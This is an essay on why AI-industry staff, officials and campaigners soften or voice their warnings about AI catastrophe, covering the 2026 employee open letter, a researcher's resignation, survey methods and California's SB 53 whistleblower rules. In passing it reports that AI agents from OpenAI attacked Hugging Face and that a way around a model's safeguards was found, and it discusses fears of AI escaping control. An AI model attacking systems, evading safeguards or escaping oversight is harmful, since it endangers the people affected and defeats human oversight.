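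Trump's officials had been questioning the motives of people who warn about AI for at least a year. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" (using regulation to hold back competitors) and of hurting start-ups with exaggerated warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by stressing what he and the administration agreed on, including a hard line on China, The Decoder reported. He already favoured strict limits on chip exports to China, so he may have been entirely sincere, but he still chose to put the views he shared with a hostile audience first. Sacks denied that he was targeting the company and said the White House had recently approved its Claude app for government use, according to Fortune (2025).

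In August 2026 Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, objected that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Amodei had just denied responsibility for the public's gloom about AI, but conceded that the industry had a trust problem (Ma (2026)).

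Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and that officials later put export controls on two of its models. The label followed a dispute over contract terms, and the export controls followed the discovery of a way around one model's safeguards, so neither was openly a punishment for warnings. Other companies might still conclude that annoying the administration is unwise.

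Legislators also answer to outside audiences. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez writes that technology companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million through two new political funds before the 2026 elections, partly to unseat politicians they considered too unfriendly to AI. She works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, and took the figure from press reports. Soares wrote in 2025 that some members of Congress had privately praised his new book on the risk of extinction from AI, but that none would endorse it publicly.

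The most common reply to calls for a slowdown concerns China. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". This can be a substantive answer, since slowing down alone might leave the danger in place and put another country in charge of it. But politicians can also use it to avoid saying whether the danger is real. JD Vance, the vice-president, took the question more seriously in 2025. When asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

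Trump's posts are a poor guide to the views of Congress as a whole. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* lists several bills, some with sponsors from both parties. One would let the commerce secretary restrict a company's AI development in the face of "imminent catastrophic risk". Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had announced another that would ban superintelligence permanently. If an expert softened her message for every politician because of the president's views, many who wanted to hear more would get the weaker version.

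### Investors and rivals

Companies that sell shares to the American public must describe the main risks to their business, and investors can sue them for omitting an important one. Their lawyers therefore prefer to list many risks, and these disclosures can be more candid than the companies' advertising. In 2018, while promoting AI to customers, Microsoft warned shareholders in its annual report that AI algorithms "may be flawed" and that training data might be biased. Alphabet, Google's parent company, added a similar warning a few months later.

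Lists of risks written for investors describe harm from the shareholder's point of view. An investor who reads "Misuse of our models could damage our reputation" learns why the share price might fall, but not who the misuse would hurt. A list of 50 risks also gives little idea of which ones seriously worry the company's own staff. A safety researcher who says on television that a model might help someone build a weapon gives a different warning from a lawyer who writes that new laws could raise costs, even if both have the same incident in mind.

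Alarming public statements do not always frighten investors away. Stocks slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay, as traders considered what a slowdown would do to demand for chips and data centres. But CBS News reported that Anthropic's share offering that November raised a record sum. Investors may have doubted that a slowdown would happen, or taken the warning as a sign of how capable the products were.

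A company that warns alone that its new model is dangerous can lose customers to competitors whose models come without the warning. The risk falls when several companies speak together, much as a single ally made it easier for the students in Asch's experiments to disagree. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared. Sacks replied that the companies could "go ahead and pace the frontier" without the government's help. That is partly fair, but no company can make the others keep such a promise, and Altman had asked for the government's help mainly with international coordination.

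### Should worried people be blunt?

People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about how openly to say so. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, co-founders of the AI company Conjecture, called for bluntness in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They had met many people in AI safety who privately thought that all progress towards AGI should stop but publicly endorsed responsible scaling policies, an early form of company safety framework. Leahy and Alfour argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, even if every sentence is true.

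Leahy and Alfour's practical argument is more persuasive. When they asked for a halt, people often told them that most AI safety experts disagreed, partly because the experts who agreed had never said so publicly. The moderates thought that a halt fell outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public treats as acceptable. Leahy and Alfour replied that the moderates were keeping it outside.

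One reader answered that "lying" was a loaded word for an omission, and that supporting a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. This seems right, as long as she admits to wanting $20 when asked. A participant in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a published conversation, agreed that when people hide their beliefs, they make honesty harder for everyone else. But she thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words, and since moving to Washington she had become more sympathetic to people who work with the government.

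Soares thinks the moderates are also making a tactical mistake. He had advised friends drafting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, to state the danger of extinction explicitly. They did not, and the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. One of the drafters concluded that a slightly weaker bill might have survived, while Soares concluded that the bill's mildness had made it look suspicious, because people who expected everyone to die would probably ask for more than annual reports. Soares concedes that he and the drafter each read the veto as support for what they already believed.

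In the online discussion of *A case for courage*, one critic argued that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack and would not have won over the companies and investors who lobbied against the actual bill. The critic also thought politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares replied that officials had surprised him with their openness as early as 2023. He also recalled thinking that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for the debate, though he admitted this might be hindsight.

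Some of the people Soares calls cowardly may disagree with him. One commenter, reasoning from a 25% chance of disaster, said he could not honestly say "this should stop", because many ways of stopping would make things worse. He compared people who say it to Iranian leftists who wanted the Shah gone without asking what would replace him. Another warned against treating a contested belief as obvious, because listeners feel the speaker takes them for idiots. Soares largely accepted this. He uses "courage" to mean naming the problem one actually fears, and he thinks people can do that politely.

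Moderating a warning can also preserve access to companies, which METR had in mind when it drafted its report on the Hugging Face attack. That access matters if investigators use it to learn things nobody else can. The argument for moderation is weaker for campaigners who have never had access.

Soares cites the reactions to his book as evidence that bluntness works. He and his co-author approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. But most elected officials and most people who work in AI, who have the most to lose, declined to comment.

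### ControlAI's record in the UK

In late 2024 ControlAI began asking British legislators to sign a statement that mentions the risk of human extinction from AI. García Martínez says that the staffers and members of parliament who saw it first all predicted that nobody would sign a statement with the word "extinction" in it. More than 100 legislators had signed by February 2026. By 5 May there were 125, with 93 in Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, according to lgonza and a co-author (2026).

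The early advice was wrong, and a group that followed it would never have found out. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues, and meetings became easier to arrange. This looks like the spiral of silence in reverse, with each signature making the next one less risky.

| What supporters of bluntness can point to | What limits it |
|---|---|
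| About 48.5% of legislators who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting | Those who agreed to meet were probably more sympathetic than average |
| About three staff gained 94 supporters a year, faster than most of eight other British campaigns | lgonza's group works with ControlAI, and the campaigns asked for different things |
| Legislators signed a statement containing "extinction" | Nobody tried a milder version on a similar group |
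| Two debates in the House of Lords followed | The government said existing rules were sufficient |

The statement is also less blunt than its reputation suggests. It attributes the word "extinction" to Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and chief executives, so signatories need not claim to know how large the risk is. In their own names, they say that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and they ask for binding regulation, which the government had already promised. ControlAI raised its preferred policy, a ban on superintelligence, more directly once legislators knew the subject. Both sides of the dispute could claim this approach as a success, because ControlAI had described the danger plainly while asking for a moderate remedy.

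Signatures alone do not change the law. The campaign has grown more prominent, and Luciana Berger, a former MP now in the House of Lords, leads it in public (Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to prevent superintelligence, but he did so as an individual member, and such bills very rarely pass, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The campaign also competed for influence with the powerful AI industry, which lgonza counts as having more than 530 meetings with ministers over roughly the same period.

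ControlAI could settle part of the argument cheaply by comparing legislators' replies to two letters. It could send one that mentions extinction to half of the legislators it has not yet contacted, and one that mentions only national security to the other half.

### Are the warnings advertising?

A company that warns that its product is dangerously powerful also tells people that the product works well enough to be powerful. Warnings may also lead to rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue spends 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $20 million spends half. A slowdown would also tend to keep the leading companies ahead, so Sacks had some reason to doubt that their motives were "purely altruistic".

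Trump drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". A strict version of the proposal might bankrupt Anthropic and a mild one might protect it from competition, but the same version could hardly do both. The details of a rule are better evidence of its likely effects than the motives of those who ask for it. California places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so its rules are poorly suited to crushing start-ups.

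People who have little to sell also face suspicion. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria* was scathing about Jacob Coxon, who gave up unvested shares when he left Anthropic, and about his image as a "Good Samaritan". Readers cannot inspect anyone's motives, but they can ask what a person gives up by making a warning and whether outsiders can check the claim. A danger can be real even when someone profits from the fear of it, as smoke detector makers do from the fear of fire.

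### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms, such as discrimination and fraud, which remained their greater concern. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, using headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The results are evidence against the view of many critics that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI is already doing.

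This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that people have a fixed amount of worry to share out. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings must choose its subjects, and a funder who pays for research on AI takeover cannot spend the same money on biased hiring software. Reading a few headlines is also different from hearing the same message for years.

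AI researchers mostly name nearer dangers than existential risk. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 replies to a survey of people who had written papers on AI. When asked what one thing worried them most, about 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 9% for misinformation, 7% for jobs and 5% for hype. When given a list, researchers and the British public most often chose the same three negative effects: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. However, 28% of the public thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 9% of researchers.

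O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3% for extinction as evidence that it gets too much attention. The figure does show that most researchers would not have raised the most prominent public warnings first. But the question allowed only one worry, and a person can think extinction quite possible and still worry more about misinformation. The figure also depends on how the answers were coded. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4%, and adding that and three others (advanced AI, safety and disempowerment) would bring the total to as much as 12%.

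The survey is also older than its date suggests, since researchers answered it in June and July 2024, two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who opened the questionnaire, but the replies analysed came from about 4% of those invited. People with strong views may have been more likely to finish.

### What false alarms cost

Someone considering a public warning may also fear being wrong, and OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is the usual cautionary example. The company released a small version in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity.

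OpenAI's caution may have been reasonable despite the outcome. The company had called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. The model may have been harmless, or the nine-month delay may have helped others prepare. The delay did little harm, but sceptics still bring up GPT-2 when a company says that a new model is too dangerous to release.

Weather forecasters have studied false alarms for longer, since about three quarters of American tornado warnings are false. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) found that tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people in areas where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. But JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), which surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the American south-east, found that a county's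 false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. Most respondents did not know the rate accurately. False alarms therefore probably do some damage, but less than forecasters fear.

People are more likely to follow a warning that gives a probability. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. Frequent false alarms made people less likely to follow the advice. When the advice included the probability of freezing, they followed it more often and made better decisions. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of freezing has not raised a false alarm if the night stays warm. The same is true of a researcher who gives a 10% chance of a serious accident before a launch that goes well.

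Residents know by morning whether a predicted tornado came, but a prediction that AI will cause extinction can remain untested for decades, giving its author no track record in the meantime. Nearer predictions are easier to check. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. If nothing like that has happened by September 2027, sceptics will call it a false alarm. However, he was predicting what a swarm could do "without the necessary guardrails", and companies may have added some by then.

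## How far do private worries exceed public statements?

Measuring how far private worries exceed public statements would require data on both from the same people. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the staff of frontier AI developers. The existing interviews and surveys cover only private worries, and only partly.

### What interviews and surveys have measured

In 2024 a company called Gladstone AI delivered a report on the security risks of advanced AI, which the US State Department had commissioned. Gladstone's staff had talked to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes what some of those employees told Gladstone in private. One thought their company was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another doubted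 that their company could contain the human-level AI it expected to build soon. Many had thought about going public but expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they did.

These interviews show that some employees kept serious worries to themselves, and why, but they cannot show how many did. Perrigo does not report how many of the 200 experts worked at AI companies, and Gladstone chose which remarks to quote in a report that called for government action.

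AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, has tried to reach more people with an anonymous survey open to anyone who works at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. It asks employees what concerns they know of, what stops people from raising concerns, how companies evaluate them and which channels staff can use. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results seem to have appeared yet.

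The main doubt about AIWI's survey results will be who answered. An employee with a grievance has more reason to visit a whistleblower group's website than a contented colleague, while a frightened one may not trust any promise of anonymity. AIWI also has to check that respondents work at these companies without learning who they are, partly by asking about trivia only insiders would know. On the same page, it promises "no metadata collection" and says it monitors metadata to catch impostors, statements that seem to conflict and might worry a nervous reader.

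The largest recent survey with published results covers people outside the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 American officials, military officers and specialists between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Its partner was the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI. The institute kept all answers confidential:

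- 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050.
- 33% expected AI to escape human control irrecoverably within ten years.
- Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable.

The institute looked for people with experience in fields such as cybersecurity, intelligence and nuclear policy, and 93% of those who answered had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they do not represent officials in general. In its main findings, the institute also doesn't compare their answers with their public statements, so these figures measure private worry but not how far it exceeds what they say in public.

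### How to count people who stay silent

Even a confidential survey can miss people who do not trust it. Political scientists have a way round this called a list experiment, in which a single answer reveals almost nothing about the person who gave it. A company could divide its staff into two groups at random and show the first group three harmless statements:

- I have worked here for more than two years.
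- I moved to a new city for this job.
- I have given a talk at a conference this year.

One group of employees sees a list of three statements, and a second group sees the same list plus a fourth, "I have withheld a safety concern." Employees report how many of the statements are true of them, but not which ones.

Suppose that the average answer is 1.4 in the first group and 1.8 in the second. Because employees were assigned to the groups at random, the harmless statements should be true about equally often in both. The extra 0.4 comes from the fourth statement, so about 40% of employees have withheld a concern. An answer of "2" in the second group doesn't reveal whether that employee has withheld one, since any two of the four statements could be true. Only an answer of "4" would reveal that someone has, so the designer should pick harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same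 employee.

This privacy makes the result less precise. If the answers have a standard deviation of 0.8 and each group has 200 people, an estimate of 40% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 24% to 56%. A direct question to the same 400 people would have a margin of about five points, if they answered honestly.

People may answer sensitive questions more honestly than one would expect. In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), Timothy Frye and colleagues used list experiments to check polls in which nearly nine in ten Russians said they supported their president, and estimated his support at about eight in ten. Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor reviewed 30 years of such experiments in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (2020) and found that direct questions were usually off by less than ten percentage points. If AI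 staff are similar, asking them directly and in confidence would produce fairly accurate answers. It would be harder to get a representative sample of staff to respond, and a list experiment does not solve that problem.

No one seems to have published a list experiment on the staff of an AI company. The company itself could run one most easily, because it could ask all its employees. But if it found that 40% had kept quiet about a concern, that figure would combine serious concerns with trivial ones, and employees who were afraid to speak with those who kept quiet because a colleague had already reported the problem.

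### From an open letter to a resignation

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace" this work, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison.

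Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the 2026 letter. Its signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and OpenAI's chief scientist. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing was therefore much safer than in 2024, when six of the 13 people behind the "right to warn" letter withheld their names, by The Hill's count. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories in 2026, or 24%, chose to be anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

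People who signed the same mild letter held very different views. About 70 of them added a public comment. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called the industry's plan to build things smarter than humans, without knowing how to control them, "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was making a catastrophe more likely. Readers could not have inferred this range of opinion from the letter alone, and more than nine in ten signatories left no comment.

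Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the letter as "softpedaling". He thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean that summer's break-ins, while some signatories meant the end of humanity. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, agreed that the wording was as ambiguous as possible, but defended it because he thought a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures. If he is right, the organisers' vague wording let more worried people sign but obscured how worried they were.

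Six weeks later, one of the signatories spoke more bluntly. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had worked on pre-training for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and had found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. But he no longer believed that any company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

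Coxon also wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press to sound reasonable, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. He named none of them, so outsiders cannot compare what any of them said in public and in private. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carries his statement at length in Turkish.

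Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic backed Coxon the same week. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Both replies appear in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

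Colleagues inside the company had already been voicing Coxon's concerns privately. "It's what we've all been saying," one employee wrote in a group chat, according to a New York Times article that The Irish Times republished. Another wrote approvingly that "Jacob took the group chat public". Within days, Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried "AI will kill us all". Some staff urged their executives to pause development. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help employees work together to hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage.

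Coxon, Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch all signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, which does not contain the word "extinction". Within six weeks, Hubinger and Kirsch went from endorsing "the option to buy time" to writing about the death of everyone. Their fears may have grown in between, but they more likely signed a statement weaker than their own views because it was the one a thousand colleagues could agree on.

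### Why people speak all at once

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that people deciding what to say in public weigh three things: whether speaking will help bring about what they want, how others will treat them, and how much they value being honest about themselves. One employee can rarely change a company's course alone, so her decision to speak depends mostly on whether her wish to be honest outweighs her concern about how others will react.

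Preference falsification goes further than self-censorship. An engineer who fears a catastrophe and says nothing has censored herself, but if she tells a journalist that she has full confidence in her company's plans, she has falsified her preference. Coxon's claims about executives mostly describe self-censorship, since he accused them of choosing their words carefully, not of saying the opposite of what they believed.

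Kuran used the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. People who hated their governments had hidden it so well that they did not know how many others felt the same. A few months later, the polling institute founded by Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, who developed the spiral of silence theory, asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes, and 76% said it had completely surprised them.

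The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already shown how a small difference between two groups can decide whether such a change happens. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), he gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. If ten employees all think a launch is dangerous and their thresholds run from 0 to 9, the employee with a threshold of 0 speaks first. The one with a threshold of 1 then speaks, followed by the one with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have spoken.

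Now change one number. The employee who needed one other speaker now needs two.

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| Average threshold | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Speakers after the first round | 1 | 1 |
| Speakers after the second round | 2 | 1 |
| Speakers in the end | 10 | 1 |

In the second office, the first employee speaks, but everyone else stays silent because they are waiting for a second person to speak. A reporter would conclude that the workforce in the first office was united and that the second office had one eccentric dissenter, although all 20 employees think the launch is dangerous. A manager who counted complaints would make the same mistake.

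The model roughly fits the events of September 2026. Coxon was willing to speak out alone, Hubinger and Marks followed almost at once, and more people spoke after them. Some signatories of the July letter had hoped for something like this. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, signed it because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the companies may need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once staff in every company, and in China, can see that the others also want to slow down.

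But nobody can observe a threshold in advance, so people can fit the model to almost any outcome after it has happened. The model also gives each person a single threshold for speaking, although signing a letter that one's chief executive has signed takes less courage than telling the public that one's employer may kill everyone. Granovetter's model also assumes that employees can all see who has spoken. At real companies, much of the talk took place in encrypted chats and at private dinners, where people could learn that their friends agreed without learning what the rest of the staff thought.

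### New fears or old ones?

Coxon's resignation may have led people to voice views they already held. Or the events of that summer may have changed their minds, in which case much less worry had gone unspoken before.

There is good evidence that the fear predates news of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, and at 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI, as Nolan notes. The following year, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The organisers said that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the worst risks, and that they wanted to make this easier. Gladstone's interviews date from before March 2024. In June 2026, Anthropic urged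 the major companies to consider a coordinated pause, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. The security officials finished answering their survey the day before Hugging Face made the attack public.

The remarks in Anthropic's group chat suggest the same thing, but they deserve some suspicion. Kuran pointed out that after a revolution succeeds, people have a reason to claim they supported it all along. An employee who had rarely thought about extinction before September might easily have joined in with "what we've all been saying". Dated messages from the spring would be much better evidence, but nobody outside the company has seen any.

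The summer's events also appear to have changed people's minds. Nine people told The New York Times that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had gathered after the July attack to discuss what to do, and that many of them agreed the companies were building AI too fast. Coxon said the attack had added to his concerns, though he described his decision as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually snapped. Commenting on the July letter, Walker Smith of Meta called the attack an undeniable warning sign, and Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years testing what AI can do, called the recent pace of progress a shock.

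These findings are compatible because believing that AI is dangerous is different from believing that companies should slow down. Many people had believed for years that AI might kill everyone. Fewer seem to have believed that their own company should slow down now, and the summer changed views on that question. thezvi has written about the danger of extinction for years, but until the attack he thought it would be premature to force companies to slow down. Afterwards he wrote that OpenAI might have to stop and solve its problems first.

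An incident can make people speak without changing what they think, so the timing of their statements cannot show whether they were already worried. In the second office, only one of the ten employees spoke. Suppose an accident at another company makes warnings sound less eccentric, and each employee now needs one fewer colleague to speak first. The two who had been waiting for two speakers now need only one, so they speak. The others follow in turn until all ten have spoken. To an outsider, it would look as though the accident had alarmed them, even though none of them is more worried than before.

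Support from chief executives would have the same effect. Amodei published his call for slower development four days after Coxon resigned, and Altman agreed with it the same day. From then on, an employee who asked for a slowdown was repeating the chief executive's position and had less reason to fear seeming too alarmist. Connor Leahy, who now works for the campaign group ControlAI, said "there's a bit of a dam break" after people had kept quiet because of that fear.

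Social pressure can also make people exaggerate their worries. A junior employee who finds the fears overblown has a reason to keep that to himself if his chief executive warns of disaster and senior staff are the most concerned, as Marks says they are at Anthropic. He might even sign a letter he half believes. His private worry would then be lower than his public statements suggest.

Anonymous surveys of the same employees in June and again in October would show better than interviews whether the summer changed their minds about the risk or mainly led them to voice views they already held. If their average risk estimate had barely moved while far more of them spoke in public, they would mainly have been voicing old views, whereas a doubled average would mean that minds had changed. AIWI's survey could serve as one of the two measurements, but not as the earlier one if it began after the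 attack.

### Who still did not speak

Most employees did not sign the letter. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi quotes, compared each company's number of signatures on the evening of 28 July with the number of people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share that signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
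| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

These percentages are rough estimates. Judging by its own hiring plans, OpenAI had only about 4,000 staff in March, which would mean nearly 9% signed. Some of the Google signatories work outside DeepMind, which makes DeepMind's percentage look too high. The number of signatures also kept rising for several days. Even with a generous correction, about nine in ten employees at each company did not sign.

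Not signing the letter is weak evidence of fear, because some people will have disagreed with it, thought it too mild, distrusted the government it was addressed to or never seen it. Leadership also made a difference that has little to do with private opinion. Anthropic's chief executive signed, and Anthropic had the highest share. That could mean his staff felt safe to sign, or that people who worry about AI prefer to work there.

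xAI, which thezvi called "conspicuously missing", was the most obvious absence from the letter, even though people could sign it anonymously. Not all of xAI's staff are content, since some had talked to reporters in secret and were among the anonymous insiders in AIWI's review. Elon Musk, who runs the company, later endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, so his staff might find it easier to speak up now.

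*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply. A Meta employee who wondered how managers would react to a signature could judge only by which senior colleagues had signed.

Most of the people who spoke openly in September were also safety specialists. Hubinger, Marks and Steele all study the dangers of AI, and their colleagues expect them to worry. Coxon, who trained models, was the exception, and he had resigned before he spoke. Few people who still build or sell the models have said anything comparable under their own names. In November, Mills reported, citing unnamed sources, that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful models were too dangerous to release.

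## What does the law protect?

Most American whistleblower laws protect only people who report violations of the law, and a company can test a dangerous AI model without violating any. In many states, the company could therefore legally fire an employee for warning a regulator about such a test.

US federal law has no general protection for private-sector employees who report a danger. They must usually show that they were reporting a particular kind of wrongdoing, such as fraud. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has for decades protected government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger. New York protects employees who report a danger to public health or safety, and so does Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters.

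Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI developer thinks the company is not monitoring a model closely enough during tests, but she knows of no law it has broken. She tells a regulator and, when nothing changes, a journalist. Whether her employer can legally punish her depends on where she works, what her job is and what the company has promised.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, protects "covered employees" who warn that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety, even if their company has broken no law. It defines covered employees as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

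A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

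Covered employees may report the danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who has authority to investigate or fix it. Large frontier developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Every quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report.

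An employee can sue if the company punishes her for making a report. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have punished her even without the report. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can make it pay her legal fees if she wins.

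The engineer must first find out whether she is a covered employee. The term could include everyone who works on information security or only the team that handles catastrophic risks. Courts may have to decide which, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

To be protected, an engineer also needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is big enough, which can be hard. If she had predicted the attack on Hugging Face exactly, she would have described a cyberattack without human oversight, but nothing close to the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. To qualify, she would have had to argue that agents capable of that attack might do something much worse.

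The engineer can also use SB 53 to report a breach of the law itself, as any employee may. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework or makes materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company's framework requires monitoring during tests, poor monitoring is a violation, and the engineer does not have to estimate casualties. She is protected even if she is wrong, as long as her belief was reasonable. However, employees have less to report if their company's framework is vague.

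None of this clearly covers her conversation with the journalist. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent.

A covered employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes "in good faith" that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" for that belief. She could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punishes her. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify her. The channel can also be slow. If she reports a danger just after a quarterly briefing, directors might not hear about it for three months, which is longer than OpenAI took to replace GPT-6 Astra.

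### Too weak or too strong?

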